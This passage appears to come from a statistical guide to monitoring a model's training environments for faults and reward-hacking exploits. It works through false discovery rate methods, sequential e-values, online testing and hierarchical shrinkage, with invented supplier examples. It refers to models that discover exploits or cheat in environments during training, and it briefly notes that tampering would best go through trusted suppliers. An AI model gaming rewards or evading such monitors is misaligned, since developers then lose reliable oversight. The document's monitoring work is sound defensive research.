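The procedure behaves as if every environment might be clean, which wastes some of its allowance when many are not. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, estimates the clean share $\pi_0$ from the large p-values. Clean environments have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while abnormal ones mostly have small p-values, so nearly everything above some value $\lambda$ should be clean:

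$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{\#\{p_i > \lambda\}}{(1-\lambda)m}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the developer estimates the share of clean environments by counting the p-values above one half and dividing by 2,000. In the running example, about 1,898 clean environments and 76 of A's should have p-values above one half, which gives an estimate of 98.7 percent. This is higher than the true share of 94.9 percent because a shift of 0.3 leaves A's environments looking almost clean. The estimate also varies by about 1.6 percentage points by chance, so the developer could not reliably use it to detect that A's 200 environments have a problem.

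Running Benjamini–Hochberg at $q/\hat\pi_0$ instead of $q$ then relaxes the cut-offs by about 1 percent, which changes nothing here. The gain can be large where real effects are common. In one of Storey's simulations, about 90 percent of the 1,000 tests had a real effect. His method found 37 percent of the effects and Benjamini–Hochberg found 7 percent at the same estimated error rate. Real effects are probably rare in collections of environments. Even if 16 percent of environments scored abnormally, the cut-offs would rise by only a fifth. The textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* makes a similar judgement, that the exact estimate of $\pi_0$ matters little when most cases are clean.

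Storey's other idea, which may be more useful to an inspection team, is to fix the cut-off and estimate the error rate instead of the reverse. Suppose a team can inspect 20 environments a week and takes the 20 highest scores. In the running example, the 20th score is about 2.67, with a p-value of 0.0038. The estimated false share is $4{,}000 \times 0.0038/20$, or 76 percent. On average the list would contain B's four abnormal environments, about two of A's and 14 clean ones. The team might well prefer to stop after four and use the other 16 inspections on environments chosen for some other reason.

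### How likely one particular flag is to be false

A list with a 10 percent false share usually contains some near-certain cases and some doubtful ones. To separate them, a developer needs the probability for a single environment. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, defines the local false discovery rate as the chance that a case is null given its exact score:

$$\mathrm{fdr}(z) = \frac{\pi_0 f_0(z)}{f(z)}$$

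Here $f_0$ is the density of clean scores (the height of their bell curve at $z$), and $f$ is the density of all scores. In a large collection, this quantity is roughly the share of clean environments among those that score close to $z$.

The most common mistake is to read an environment's q-value as the probability that its flag is false. The q-value is the lowest limit $q$ at which the procedure would flag that environment, so it describes an average over the whole list flagged at that limit, on which the environment comes last. In *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025) simulated 3,000 tests, 150 of which had real effects of two standard deviations. Among tests with a q-value near 25 percent, about half had no real effect.

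The gap between the q-value and the local rate can be wider still. B's environment with a score of 3.9 has a q-value of 4.8 percent. Its local rate depends on how common such abnormal environments are. Ignoring supplier A, suppose there is about one per unit of score between 3 and 7. At a score of 3.9, clean environments have a density of 0.75 per unit, so the local rate is $0.75/(0.75+1)$, or 43 percent. At a score of 4.8, it is 1.5 percent. An inspector can therefore expect to find a fault in the environment at 4.8, but has little better than even odds of finding one at 3.9.

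The 43 percent is uncertain because it depends on how common abnormal environments are. It would be 60 percent if they were half as common and 27 percent if they were twice as common, and four examples are too few to show which is right. In general, the numerator is easier to estimate than the density of all scores, particularly in the far tail, where there are few environments.

A local rate lets the developer weigh false flags against missed faults directly. Xiang and colleagues show that if a false flag is $\lambda$ times as bad as a missed fault (a different $\lambda$ from Storey's), the best fixed rule is to flag whatever has a local rate of at most $1/(1+\lambda)$. If a missed fault is four times as bad as a wasted inspection, $\lambda$ is one quarter and the limit is 80 percent. Under the assumptions above, the developer should then inspect everything that scores over about 3.45, and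 should expect about one clean environment among them. If a wasted inspection is instead four times as bad as a missed fault, the limit is 20 percent and the threshold rises to about 4.2. An overall false discovery rate of 20 percent would then be a poor target, because two of every ten flags would be false and their harm would cancel the benefit of the eight correct ones.

Xiang and colleagues also analyse a procedure that limits the chance that the weakest flag on the list is false. It flags the $k$ smallest p-values, where $k$ maximizes $\alpha k/m - p_{(k)}$. If the p-values are independent, the chance that the weakest flag is false is exactly $m_0\alpha/m$. In the running example, the procedure flags three of B's environments at a limit of 10 percent and narrowly flags all four at 20 percent.

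None of this helps with supplier A, because any list long enough to include its environments would contain mostly clean ones. Efron describes the same problem in prostate cancer data, where any list that included most of the genes that truly differed would also include a large share that did not.

### When scores rise and fall together

The proof above assumed independent p-values, but environments that share a judge model, a grading template or a comparison group will not have them. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within $q$ under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this requires that a high score in one clean environment never makes high scores elsewhere less likely. For normally distributed scores, it is enough that no clean environment's score is negatively correlated with any other score.

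Shared graders and templates would mostly produce positive correlations. Subtracting a group's average also creates slight negative correlations, about −0.005 between any two environments in a group of 200, which are too small to worry about. Conformal p-values that share one reference set are also dependent, and Benjamini–Hochberg is the standard choice for them too.

For any other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli replace $q$ with a smaller limit:

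$$\frac{q}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}}$$

For 4,000 tests the sum is about 8.9, so a limit of 10 percent becomes 1.13 percent. The fourth cut-off in the running example falls from 0.0001 to 0.000011, and the procedure no longer flags B's environment, which scored 3.9. For short lists of flags, the correction is stricter than Bonferroni at the same level, because its $k$-th cut-off is higher than Bonferroni's only from the ninth flag on. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the correction "very often unneeded", and a developer whose scores are positively correlated has little reason to use it.

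Correlation does more harm to the reliability of any single list. *False Discovery Rate Control* reports a simulation with 3,000 scores, of which 150 had a real shift of 2.5, and a limit of 10 percent. With independent scores, the false share averaged 9.5 percent with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. With modest correlations, whose root-mean-square value was 0.1, the average fell to 7.5 percent but the standard deviation rose to 6.4 points. The false share varied by a factor of ten, and was high when the null scores happened to be more spread out than usual and low when they were bunched together.

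When features are strongly correlated, the procedure can occasionally report a large number of false discoveries at once. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) ran it on simulated data and on real biological data with shuffled labels, so that every discovery was false. In DNA methylation data, it reported nothing in more than 95 percent of datasets, as it should at a limit of 5 percent, but in the rest it sometimes reported as many as 20 percent of all features. In metabolite data, which are more strongly correlated, it reported up to about 85 percent of features.

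A collection of environments could behave in the same way. Suppose that every environment is clean, but an update to a shared judge model raises all 4,000 scores by one standard deviation. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10 percent would flag every score above about 2.4, or about 310 environments, and all of these flags would be false because of the one update. A sudden burst of flags is therefore a reason to check the judge, the comparison groups and the fitted null distribution before inspecting any environment. Refitting the centre and spread at each check would remove this error, but not one that affected only some environments, such as those built on one template.

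Kanduri and colleagues also compared remedies. Bonferroni and related corrections produced the fewest false findings but also detected the fewest real effects. Benjamini–Hochberg detected the most real effects but had many bad episodes, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction fell between them on both measures. Benjamini–Hochberg still seems the best default for inspections, where a bad episode wastes time and is fairly easy to recognise. All these error rates apply to a single check of the collection. Repeated checks during a run need further protection.

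### Different cut-offs for different environments

So far every environment has faced the same standard, but a developer may have reason to trust some types more than others, such as those its own engineers wrote. Efron mentions a weighted version of Benjamini–Hochberg, due to Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman, for classes that differ in how likely they are to be null. In its usual form, the developer gives each environment a weight $w_i$, makes the weights average 1, and runs the procedure on $p_i/w_i$. The earlier proof changes only in that a clean environment now contributes $w_iq/m$ to the false share, and these contributions still add up to at most $q$.

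Suppose the trusted half of the 4,000 environments gets a weight of 0.4 and the other half gets 1.6. For the fourth flag, the required score becomes about 3.94 in the trusted half and 3.60 in the rest, compared with 3.72 without weights. A fourfold difference in weight therefore moves the threshold by only a third of a standard deviation, but B's environment, at 3.9, would not be flagged if B were in the trusted half. The developer must fix the weights before seeing the scores, and should remember that someone who wants to tamper with environments would do best to work through a trusted supplier.

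The cut-offs also depend on which environments go into the test. In his lecture notes, Breheny describes a dishonest statistician who adds ten results already known to be positive, which loosens the cut-off enough for an eleventh to count as positive. A developer could do this by accident. If ten environments that inspectors already know to be broken stay in the collection, the cut-off for the next one rises from 0.000025 to 0.00027. On average, one clean environment in a collection of this size has a p-value that low. Conversely, if a supplier delivered 8,000 trivial clean environments, every cut-off would fall to a third of its value, and B's fourth abnormal environment would not be flagged.

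Efron asks when different groups should be tested together. His main example compares brain scans of six dyslexic children and six other children at 15,443 locations. A combined analysis that controlled the share of false flags at 10 percent flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When he analysed the halves separately, he found 281 flags in the front and none in the back. Combining the halves had made the test too strict for the front and too lenient for the back. Coding tasks and simulated websites could differ in the same way if faults are common in one type and rare in the other.

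He gives a formula that links the two analyses. For a group $G$,

$$\mathrm{fdr}_G(z) = \mathrm{fdr}(z) \times \frac{\text{share of } G \text{ among null cases at score } z}{\text{share of } G \text{ among all cases at score } z}$$

If simulated websites make up 10 percent of clean environments at a score of 3 but 30 percent of all environments at that score, the local rate for a website is a third of the combined one. The formula also gives a way to check whether the groups have the same null distribution. If they do, each group's share should stay constant near a score of zero, where almost every environment is clean. In the brain data the shares weren't constant, because the back half's scores were centred about 0.35 lower.

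The formula also helps with groups too small to analyse alone, because it only has to correct the combined rate. Efron applied it to a study of 10,100 genes in which the combined test had flagged only one. The group consisted of 40 genes that a known cancer gene is supposed to activate. After the correction for group membership, six of the 40 had a local rate below 10 percent.

Splitting a test reduces accuracy somewhat. Efron suggests that the expected number of cases beyond the cut-off should be at least ten, which means about 1,000 cases if the cut-off is near the top 1 percent. Splitting usually preserves control of the false discovery rate, which is a proportion, as long as each group is large and contains some real effects. By contrast, splitting a Bonferroni test into two halves, each at the original level, doubles the permitted chance of a false flag.

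That proviso rules out splitting the environments by supplier and running a separate Benjamini–Hochberg test on each group. Each of the 18 clean suppliers would have a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag, so the chance that at least one of them got a false flag would be 85 percent. On average, over a third of all flags would be false, instead of a tenth. If the environments were instead split into four types of 1,000 each, with B's four abnormal ones all in the same type, the average would be about 16 percent. Methods that test suppliers first avoid the problem by choosing which suppliers to examine before testing their individual environments.

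Efron's brain data also include a close parallel to supplier A, a band of 1,956 locations whose scores were higher across their whole range, not just at the top. When he fitted a separate null distribution to the band (mean 0.65, standard deviation 1.44), no location in it stood out any longer. The shift might have come from the scanner or from a real difference between the children, but either way there was no reason to single out the band's highest scores. Similarly, supplier A's highest-scoring environment is no more suspect than its other 199.

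## Testing the same environments repeatedly during a run

The methods so far assume that the developer checks the collection once. But a training run can last for weeks, and the model may discover an exploit at any point. The developer therefore has to keep checking, and each check is another chance for a false flag.

### How false flags add up

Suppose the developer in the running example scores all 4,000 environments 100 times during a run, each time on fresh rollouts, and flags every score above 3. Each round of scoring gives about 5.1 false flags, so 100 rounds give about 510. These fall on about 480 different environments, or about one clean environment in eight.

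Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't solve this, because its limit applies to each check separately. With the limit set at 10 percent, a typical check flags supplier B's four abnormal environments, plus an average of about one clean environment every two checks. The clean ones are mostly different each time, so after 100 checks, a list of every environment ever flagged would contain B's four, perhaps eight of A's and about 50 clean ones, making roughly 80 percent of the list false.

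If the developer knows the number of checks in advance, raising the threshold from 3 to 4.2 brings the total back to about five false flags for the whole run. The increase in missed faults is modest, because each faulty environment is also checked 100 times. For example, an environment that averages 3.9 will exceed 4.2 in about 38 percent of checks.

The developer might instead score each environment on all its rollouts since the start of the run, which makes the estimates more precise. Successive scores then share most of their data, so false flags accumulate more slowly, but they never stop. Over 100 equally spaced checks at a threshold of 3, about 1.7 percent of clean environments, or roughly 65, are flagged at least once, compared with 0.135 percent at a single check. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that someone who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below a fixed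 level is certain to succeed eventually, even when nothing is wrong. In its simulations, the false-positive rate was more than double the intended one by 10,000 observations. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) cites simulations in which the rate typically exceeded 50 percent.

An ordinary p-value of 5 percent is valid only if the time of the test was fixed in advance. A developer who tests repeatedly and stops at the first low p-value has picked the moment when chance made the environment look worst.

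### Evidence that stays valid whenever one stops

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It can be pictured as the balance from a series of bets. The developer starts by betting one unit of money against the claim that an environment is clean, at odds that are fair if the claim is true, and bets the whole balance again after each check. If the environment is clean, no rule for when to stop makes these bets profitable on average. The expected balance is therefore at most 1 whenever and for whatever reason the developer stops, so the final balance is still an e-value.

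Suppose the developer stops as soon as the balance reaches 20. If a clean environment reaches 20 with probability $P$, the expected balance is at least $20P$. The expected balance can't exceed 1, so $P$, the chance of a false alarm, is at most 5 percent, no matter how many times the developer checks.

For environment scores, the bet can be a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a score is under a suspected shift of $\delta$ with how probable it is for a clean environment. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the ratio for a score $z_t$ in check $t$ and the running product are

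$$L_t = e^{\delta z_t - \delta^2/2}, \qquad E_t = L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_t$$

The table follows one invented environment through six checks on fresh rollouts, with $\delta = 1$.

| Check | Score | Likelihood ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.95 | 9.0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.00 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.23 | 27.1 |

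The product passes 20 at the sixth check, although no single score was remarkable. An ordinary test of the six scores together, planned in advance, would have given a p-value of 0.5 percent. The e-value gives weaker evidence, corresponding to a p-value of at most 1/27, or 3.7 percent, because it allows stopping at any time.

A poor guess for $\delta$ slows detection but doesn't invalidate the test. A developer who is unsure can compute the product for several values of $\delta$ and average the results, since an average of e-values is also an e-value.

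The harder requirement is that each ratio must have an expected value of at most 1 for a clean environment, given everything that happened before. Stable differences between clean environments violate this. An environment that scores 1 in the first check because its tasks happen to suit the model will probably score about 1 in the second as well, and the product of its ratios will grow as if it had a fault. Widening the null distribution to allow for overdispersion makes a single check accurate, but every later check still counts the same deviation again. Comparing each environment with its own past is safer here, although it misses some early faults.

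Small errors in the assumed mean of clean scores also compound. If clean scores are centred on 0.1 instead of 0, each ratio with $\delta = 1$ has an expected value of 1.105, and the expected product after 100 checks is about 22,000.

### Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values as e-BH. With $m$ environments and a limit of $q$, the developer sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ where the $k$-th e-value is at least $m/(kq)$, and flags the top $k$ environments. In the running example, with a 10 percent limit, the cut-off is $40{,}000/k$. The next table uses likelihood ratios with $\delta = 4$ from a single check.

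| Rank | Score | e-value | e-BH cut-off, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 13,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 540,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 73,000 | 13,333 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The procedure flags three of B's environments, while the original flagged all four. But the fourth environment's e-value of 2,000 carries over to the next check, where any second score above about 2.4 will raise it past 10,000.

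The proof is shorter than the one for p-values. Suppose the procedure raises $R$ flags. Every flagged environment has an e-value $e$ of at least $m/(Rq)$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{1}{R} \le \frac{q\,e}{m}$$

Each false flag adds $1/R$ to the false share, so a clean environment contributes at most $qe/m$. The expected value of $e$ is at most 1, so the expected contribution is at most $q/m$, and the expected contributions of all $m_0$ clean environments sum to at most $m_0q/m$. Expected values add even when the quantities are dependent, so this limit holds under any dependence between environments, without the factor of 8.9 that Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction would impose on 4,000 p-values.

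Wang and Ramdas also show that if the expected e-values for clean environments can be as high as $1 + \varepsilon$, the false discovery rate can be as high as $q(1+\varepsilon)$. An error of 20 percent therefore raises a 10 percent limit to 12 percent, which is tolerable, but the compounded error of 22,000 leaves no protection.

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that in practice e-BH's false discovery rate is often far below the limit, so it misses faults it could have flagged. It does especially badly when the developer has only p-values and converts them to e-values. With the conversion $e = p^{-1/2} - 1$, one of several that Wang and Ramdas describe, B's four environments get e-values of about 43,400, 4,155, 1,122 and 143, and e-BH flags only the first. For a single check with positively correlated scores, ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg is better.

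Repeating e-BH at every check also requires each environment's e-value to stay valid given the history of all the environments, not just its own. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) explain in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that this is because the decision to stop depends on all of them. Training could break this condition. If a skill the model learns in one coding environment raises its pass rate in a second at the next check, the first environment's score predicts the second's. A developer could then stop when the second environment's future score is likely to be high. The condition still holds if new scores depend on the past only through circumstances the developer has recorded and adjusted for.

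### Deciding on environments one at a time

Both versions of Benjamini–Hochberg need the complete list of p-values before they flag anything. A developer that receives new environments throughout a run may have to accept or inspect each one before the next arrives. Methods for this problem control the online false discovery rate.

Most online testing methods build on alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error as a budget. *Online error control for platform trials* (2022) describes how each test uses up part of the budget and each discovery restores some. In a simple version, the p-value cut-offs of all tests so far may add up to at most $q$ times the number of flags (or $q$ if there are none). With $q$ at 10 percent, the cut-offs can total 0.1 before the second flag and 0.3 after the third. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes a variant called SAFFRON, which preserves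 more of the budget by deducting nothing for tests with fairly small p-values. The guarantees for these methods assume that the p-values are independent or positively dependent.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, replace the p-values with e-values and allow more general dependence. The $j$-th environment gets a flag if its e-value is at least $1/\alpha_j$, and the developer chooses the levels $\alpha_j$ so that

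$$\sum_j \frac{\alpha_j}{R_{j-1}+1} \le q$$

where $R_{j-1}$ is the number of flags before test $j$. The proof resembles the one for e-BH. If test $j$ raises a flag, the final list will contain at least $R_{j-1}+1$ flags, so this flag can never make up more than $1/(R_{j-1}+1)$ of it. Each e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 for a clean environment, given the earlier decisions.

Suppose the developer has a budget of 10 percent and uses 1/4,000 of what remains on each test. The first environment needs an e-value of 40,000 to be flagged. After 2,000 tests, about 61 percent of the budget is left, so an environment needs an e-value of about 66,000 if there have been no flags, or about 16,500 if there have been three. Each flag lowers the e-value needed in later tests but, unlike in alpha-investing, doesn't refill the budget.

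In simulations with correlated data and a 5 percent limit, Zhang and colleagues' method e-LORD found 70.0 percent of the real effects over 500 tests and 70.1 percent over 1,000. An earlier e-value method, e-LOND, found 30.9 and 23.9 percent. Real effects made up 40 percent of those tests, far more than a developer should expect among environments. When the initial share of the budget was $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tests, e-LORD found only 22.2 percent of the effects over 500 tests. A developer therefore needs a reasonable idea of how many tests are coming.

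The researchers also searched seven months of New York taxi passenger counts for unusual half-hours. With a limit of 20 percent, SAFFRON flagged 595, of which 36 percent fell outside the five known events, such as a snowstorm and the marathon. A p-value version of the new method flagged 201, of which 19.7 percent fell outside those events. Some of these outside flags may have been real anomalies, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the error rate.

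### When the budget runs out

Over a long run with few discoveries, the budget shrinks until almost no environment can be flagged, which statisticians call alpha-death. In the example above, checking the whole collection ten times takes 40,000 tests. If none of them led to a flag, the next environment would need an e-value of nearly 900 million to be flagged.

One response is to let old decisions fade. The decaying-memory false discovery rate gives a flag from test $j$ a weight of $d^{\,t-j}$ at test $t$, with $d$ slightly below 1. Shiraishi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications*, use this form in a design for low-power sensor networks:

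$$E\left[\frac{\sum_{\text{false flags } j} d^{\,t-j}}{\max\left(1,\ \sum_{\text{all flags } j} d^{\,t-j}\right)}\right] \le q$$

Zhang and colleagues offer a decaying-memory version of e-LORD, but it still draws on a fixed total that can run out. A cruder rule avoids this by using the same p-value cut-off, $q(1-d)$, for every test. The weights add up to at most $1/(1-d)$, so the expected weighted number of false flags is at most $q$. The ratio can't exceed that weighted number, because its denominator is never below 1, so its expected value is also at most $q$. To remember about ten checks, or 40,000 tests, the developer sets $d = 1 - 1/40{,}000$. With $q$ at 10 percent, the cut-off is 0.0000025, a score of about 4.56, for as long as the run lasts. The collection would then produce about one false flag per 100 checks. The bound on the ratio holds under any dependence between tests, even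 when checks reuse old rollouts.

But the limit applies at each time fixed in advance, not at a moment the developer picks because a flag has just appeared, which is when a team is most likely to act.

### Error over patience

Engineers monitoring a process for sudden changes usually judge a method by its average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing changes. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review this approach and explain why it needs adjusting when many data streams can change separately. If each clean environment raised a false alarm once in 10,000 checks on average, and the alarms were independent, a collection of 4,000 would produce its first after two or three checks of the whole collection.

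Setting a run length for the whole collection isn't enough either. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that any method with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100 percent. Such a method will eventually raise an alarm even if the collection is clean. A team that waits for that alarm before acting will then be acting only on false flags, whether the alarm came after ten checks or 10,000.

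Their alternative, error over patience, divides the error by the expected length of the wait:

$$\text{error over patience} = \text{worst case of } \frac{\text{false discovery rate when monitoring stops}}{\text{expected number of checks before it stops}}$$

The worst case covers every stopping rule with a finite expected wait and every pattern of times at which environments go wrong. If this ratio is at most $a$, a team that expects to stop within $B$ checks has a false discovery rate of at most $aB$. To keep that rate at or below 10 percent with $B = 100$, the team would set $a = 0.001$. This also guarantees an average run length of at least $1/a$, or 1,000 checks, for a clean collection.

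The procedure that meets this standard, e-d-BH, keeps a running total for each environment instead of a running product:

$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\,L_t, \qquad M_0 = 0$$

In betting terms, the developer adds one new unit before every check. The expected total for a clean environment can then grow, but never beyond the expected number of checks. The running total detects a late fault faster than the simple product does. Suppose an environment scores exactly 0 for 50 checks and then the model finds an exploit that shifts its scores to 1. With $\delta = 1$, the simple product has fallen to about $10^{-11}$ and needs 50 more checks to return to 1. The running total has settled at about 1.5 and starts to climb immediately.

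At each check, e-d-BH finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest total is at least $m/(ak)$. In the running example, that cut-off is 4 million divided by $k$. An environment with a shift of 1 would reach 4 million after about 30 checks. B's fourth environment would reach it after two checks if it kept scoring 3.9 and the developer used $\delta = 4$. One of A's environments, with a shift of 0.3 and $\delta = 0.3$, would need about 270 checks, and the run would end before then.

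The guarantee allows dependence between environments, but each environment's likelihood ratio must stay valid given the history of all the environments. Repeated e-BH needs the same condition. The guarantee covers the flags in place when monitoring stops, not the list of every flag ever raised. It does not yet cover permanently removing flagged environments, or environments that change more than once. Both gaps matter here because a developer will often withdraw a flagged environment, repair it and put it back.

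Dandapanthula and Ramdas also describe a stricter option that limits the ordinary false discovery rate at any stopping time. It splits one unit of money into bets on all possible starting times, for instance $1/(j(j+1))$ on a fault that begins at check $j$. A clean collection then has at most a 10 percent chance of ever producing a flag. But the bet on a fault that starts at check 50 is only 1/2,550 of a unit, so flagging that fault takes 2,550 times as much evidence as it would with a full unit. Controlling error over patience takes 100 times as much evidence in a run of 100 checks, whenever the fault starts, so it is probably the better choice for faults that the model discovers late in training.

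### Results in simulations

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams over 400 observations, with a limit of 5 percent, and stopped each run at the first report. When no stream changed, e-d-BH made a false report in 2.7 percent of runs. An older method applies Benjamini–Hochberg at each time step to p-values from a running statistic. Its false discovery rate was about the intended 5 percent at times fixed in advance, but 90.6 percent at its first report.

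Dividing the older method's limit by 400 cut its false reports to 0.4 percent but made it slower. When half of the streams shifted by 0.5 after 100 observations, its first report came about 38 observations after the change, compared with 29 for e-d-BH. A Bayesian method that assumed a particular pattern of change times was faster than e-d-BH when the assumption was true, taking 26 observations after the first change to make a report, compared with 53. When no stream changed, the Bayesian method made a false report in 95 percent of runs.

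Another experiment measured how long each method took to identify 80 percent of the 50 changed streams at once.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 400 observations, no changes | Observations needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 76.9 |
| Bonferroni version of the same procedure | 3.1% | 112.0 |
| Separate monitors, no correction for the number of streams | 97.0% | 67.9 |

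The uncorrected monitors detected the shift only about nine observations sooner than e-d-BH, and they raised a false alarm in almost every clean run. In these simulations the size of the shift and the behaviour of clean streams were known exactly, which a developer can't expect with real environments.

The developer can detect a change much faster by testing only whether any environment has changed. In a test with 50 streams, half of which shifted by 0.4, e-d-BH took about 27 observations to raise an alarm. A method that added up the evidence from all the streams took eight, with a similar average run length, but it could not identify which streams had changed. The same kind of pooling is suited to Supplier A's environments, whose shifts are too weak to identify individually within 100 checks.

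## Steadying noisy estimates with a hierarchical model

Pooling can also improve the estimate for a single environment. A developer can estimate how often the model cheats in one environment from that environment's own rollouts, but there may be few of them. The other environments give a rough idea of which rates are plausible. A hierarchical model combines both sources of evidence. It treats each environment's true rate as a draw from a common distribution and moves each noisy estimate towards the middle of that distribution. This adjustment, called shrinkage, is stronger when an environment has less data.

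### Why the smallest environments look the most extreme

Abraham de Moivre showed in 1730 that the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) gives five examples of serious mistakes people have made by ignoring this.

Suppose a judge model marks 2 percent of rollouts as suspicious in every clean environment. A developer has 1,000 clean environments with 16 rollouts each and another 1,000 with 640 each. About four of the small environments will have three or more marked rollouts, a rate of nearly 19 percent or higher, and over 700 will have none. Among the large ones, the highest rate will usually be about 4 percent and the lowest about 0.5 percent. A ranking by raw rate would put small environments at both the top and the bottom, although all 2,000 are equally clean. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates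 Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) describes the same pattern in maps of cancer rates by county, where poorly sampled areas have a disproportionate share of the very high and very low rates.

### A worked example with counts

In two more invented environments, the judge marked 3 of 16 rollouts as suspicious in X and 60 of 640 in Y. The raw rates are 18.8 percent and 9.4 percent, so X looks twice as bad.

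The developer now needs a prior, meaning a description of which rates are plausible before looking at an environment's own data. A convenient choice for rates is the beta distribution, which has a mean $m$ and a strength $\kappa$. If $r$ of $n$ rollouts are suspicious, the posterior (the updated distribution) has the mean

$$\hat\theta = \frac{r + \kappa m}{n + \kappa}$$

A prior with a mean of 2 percent and a strength of 50 has the same effect as adding 50 imaginary rollouts to every environment, one of them suspicious. X's estimate becomes 4/66, or 6.1 percent, and Y's becomes 61/690, or 8.8 percent, which reverses their ranking.

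| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious rollouts | 3 of 16 | 60 of 640 |
| Raw rate | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| Chance that it exceeds 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Chance that it exceeds 15% | 0.8% | under 0.001% |

Y is almost certainly worse than the average environment, but only X could plausibly have a very high rate. A developer looking for severe faults should therefore give X more rollouts.

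X would stay ahead if the prior were worth fewer than about 22 rollouts. A prior worth 50 rollouts means that true rates typically differ from the mean by about 2 percentage points, and one worth 22 means about 3 points. The developer therefore has to estimate how much true rates vary between environments, and a modest error can change which environment gets inspected first.

### The weight in the normal model

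For scores and transformed pass rates, it is easier to use bell curves throughout. Suppose the observed statistic $y_i$ varies around the environment's true value $\theta_i$ with sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the true values vary around a centre $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$:

$$y_i \sim N(\theta_i, \sigma_i^2), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

Multiplying the two bell curves gives the posterior for $\theta_i$, which is another bell curve. Its peak is where the pull of the data balances the pull of the prior:

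$$\frac{y_i - \theta_i}{\sigma_i^2} = \frac{\theta_i - \mu}{\tau^2}$$

Solving for $\theta_i$ gives the estimate

$$\hat\theta_i = w_i y_i + (1 - w_i)\mu, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}$$

The weight $w_i$ on the environment's own data is the variance between environments divided by the total variance. The posterior variance is $w_i\sigma_i^2$, so shrinkage also reduces uncertainty. In the beta-binomial example, the weight is $n/(n+\kappa)$, which is 24 percent for X and 93 percent for Y.

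The earlier environment had a pass rate of 60 percent over 400 rollouts, in a group averaging 50 percent. On the arcsine scale, the sampling standard error was 0.025 and the standard deviation between clean environments was 0.05. The weight on the environment's own pass rate is therefore 0.8, and the estimate falls from 60 to 58 percent. With 100 rollouts the weight would be 0.5, and with 16 it would be 0.14.

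Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011), in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, point out that $w_i$ is also the correlation between two measurements of the same unit, if both have the same sampling variance. So if two equal batches of rollouts give pass rates that barely correlate across environments, the developer should heavily shrink estimates from batches of that size.

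### Adding a level for suppliers

Environments from one supplier may resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the collection. A third level allows for this. Environment $i$ from supplier $j$ has a true value that varies around the supplier's centre $\mu_j$, and the suppliers' centres vary around the centre $M$ of the whole collection:

$$y_{ij} \sim N(\theta_{ij}, \sigma^2), \qquad \theta_{ij} \sim N(\mu_j, \tau^2), \qquad \mu_j \sim N(M, \omega^2)$$

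If the supplier has $n_j$ environments, their average $\bar y_j$ varies around $\mu_j$ with variance $V_j = (\sigma^2 + \tau^2)/n_j$. The developer shrinks that average towards the collection, then shrinks each environment towards the result:

$$\hat\mu_j = W_j\bar y_j + (1 - W_j)M, \qquad W_j = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + V_j}$$

$$\hat\theta_{ij} = w\,y_{ij} + (1 - w)\hat\mu_j$$

The same idea works for counts. If the other environments from X's supplier gave a prior mean of 6 percent instead of 2 percent, X's estimate would rise from 6.1 to 9.1 percent. With a prior mean of 0.5 percent, it would drop to 4.9 percent.

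In the running example, each supplier's average has a sampling variance of about 1/200, or 0.005. The true averages also have a variance of about 0.005, mostly because of supplier A, so $W_j$ is about one half. A's average score of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.16, and a typical environment from A gets about the same estimate. A model without the supplier level would estimate only 0.03 for that environment, because its own score is too noisy to get much weight.

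### Estimating the prior

Empirical Bayes estimates the centre and the variances from the collection, then treats those estimates as exact. In the two-level model, for instance, the developer can estimate $\tau^2$ as in the additive correction for overdispersion. Full Bayes gives the centre and variances prior distributions and averages the results over their plausible values. Jones and Spiegelhalter expect the two methods to agree closely when there are many units, and note that a spreadsheet is enough for empirical Bayes. With few units, they recommend full Bayes or a correction for the extra uncertainty.

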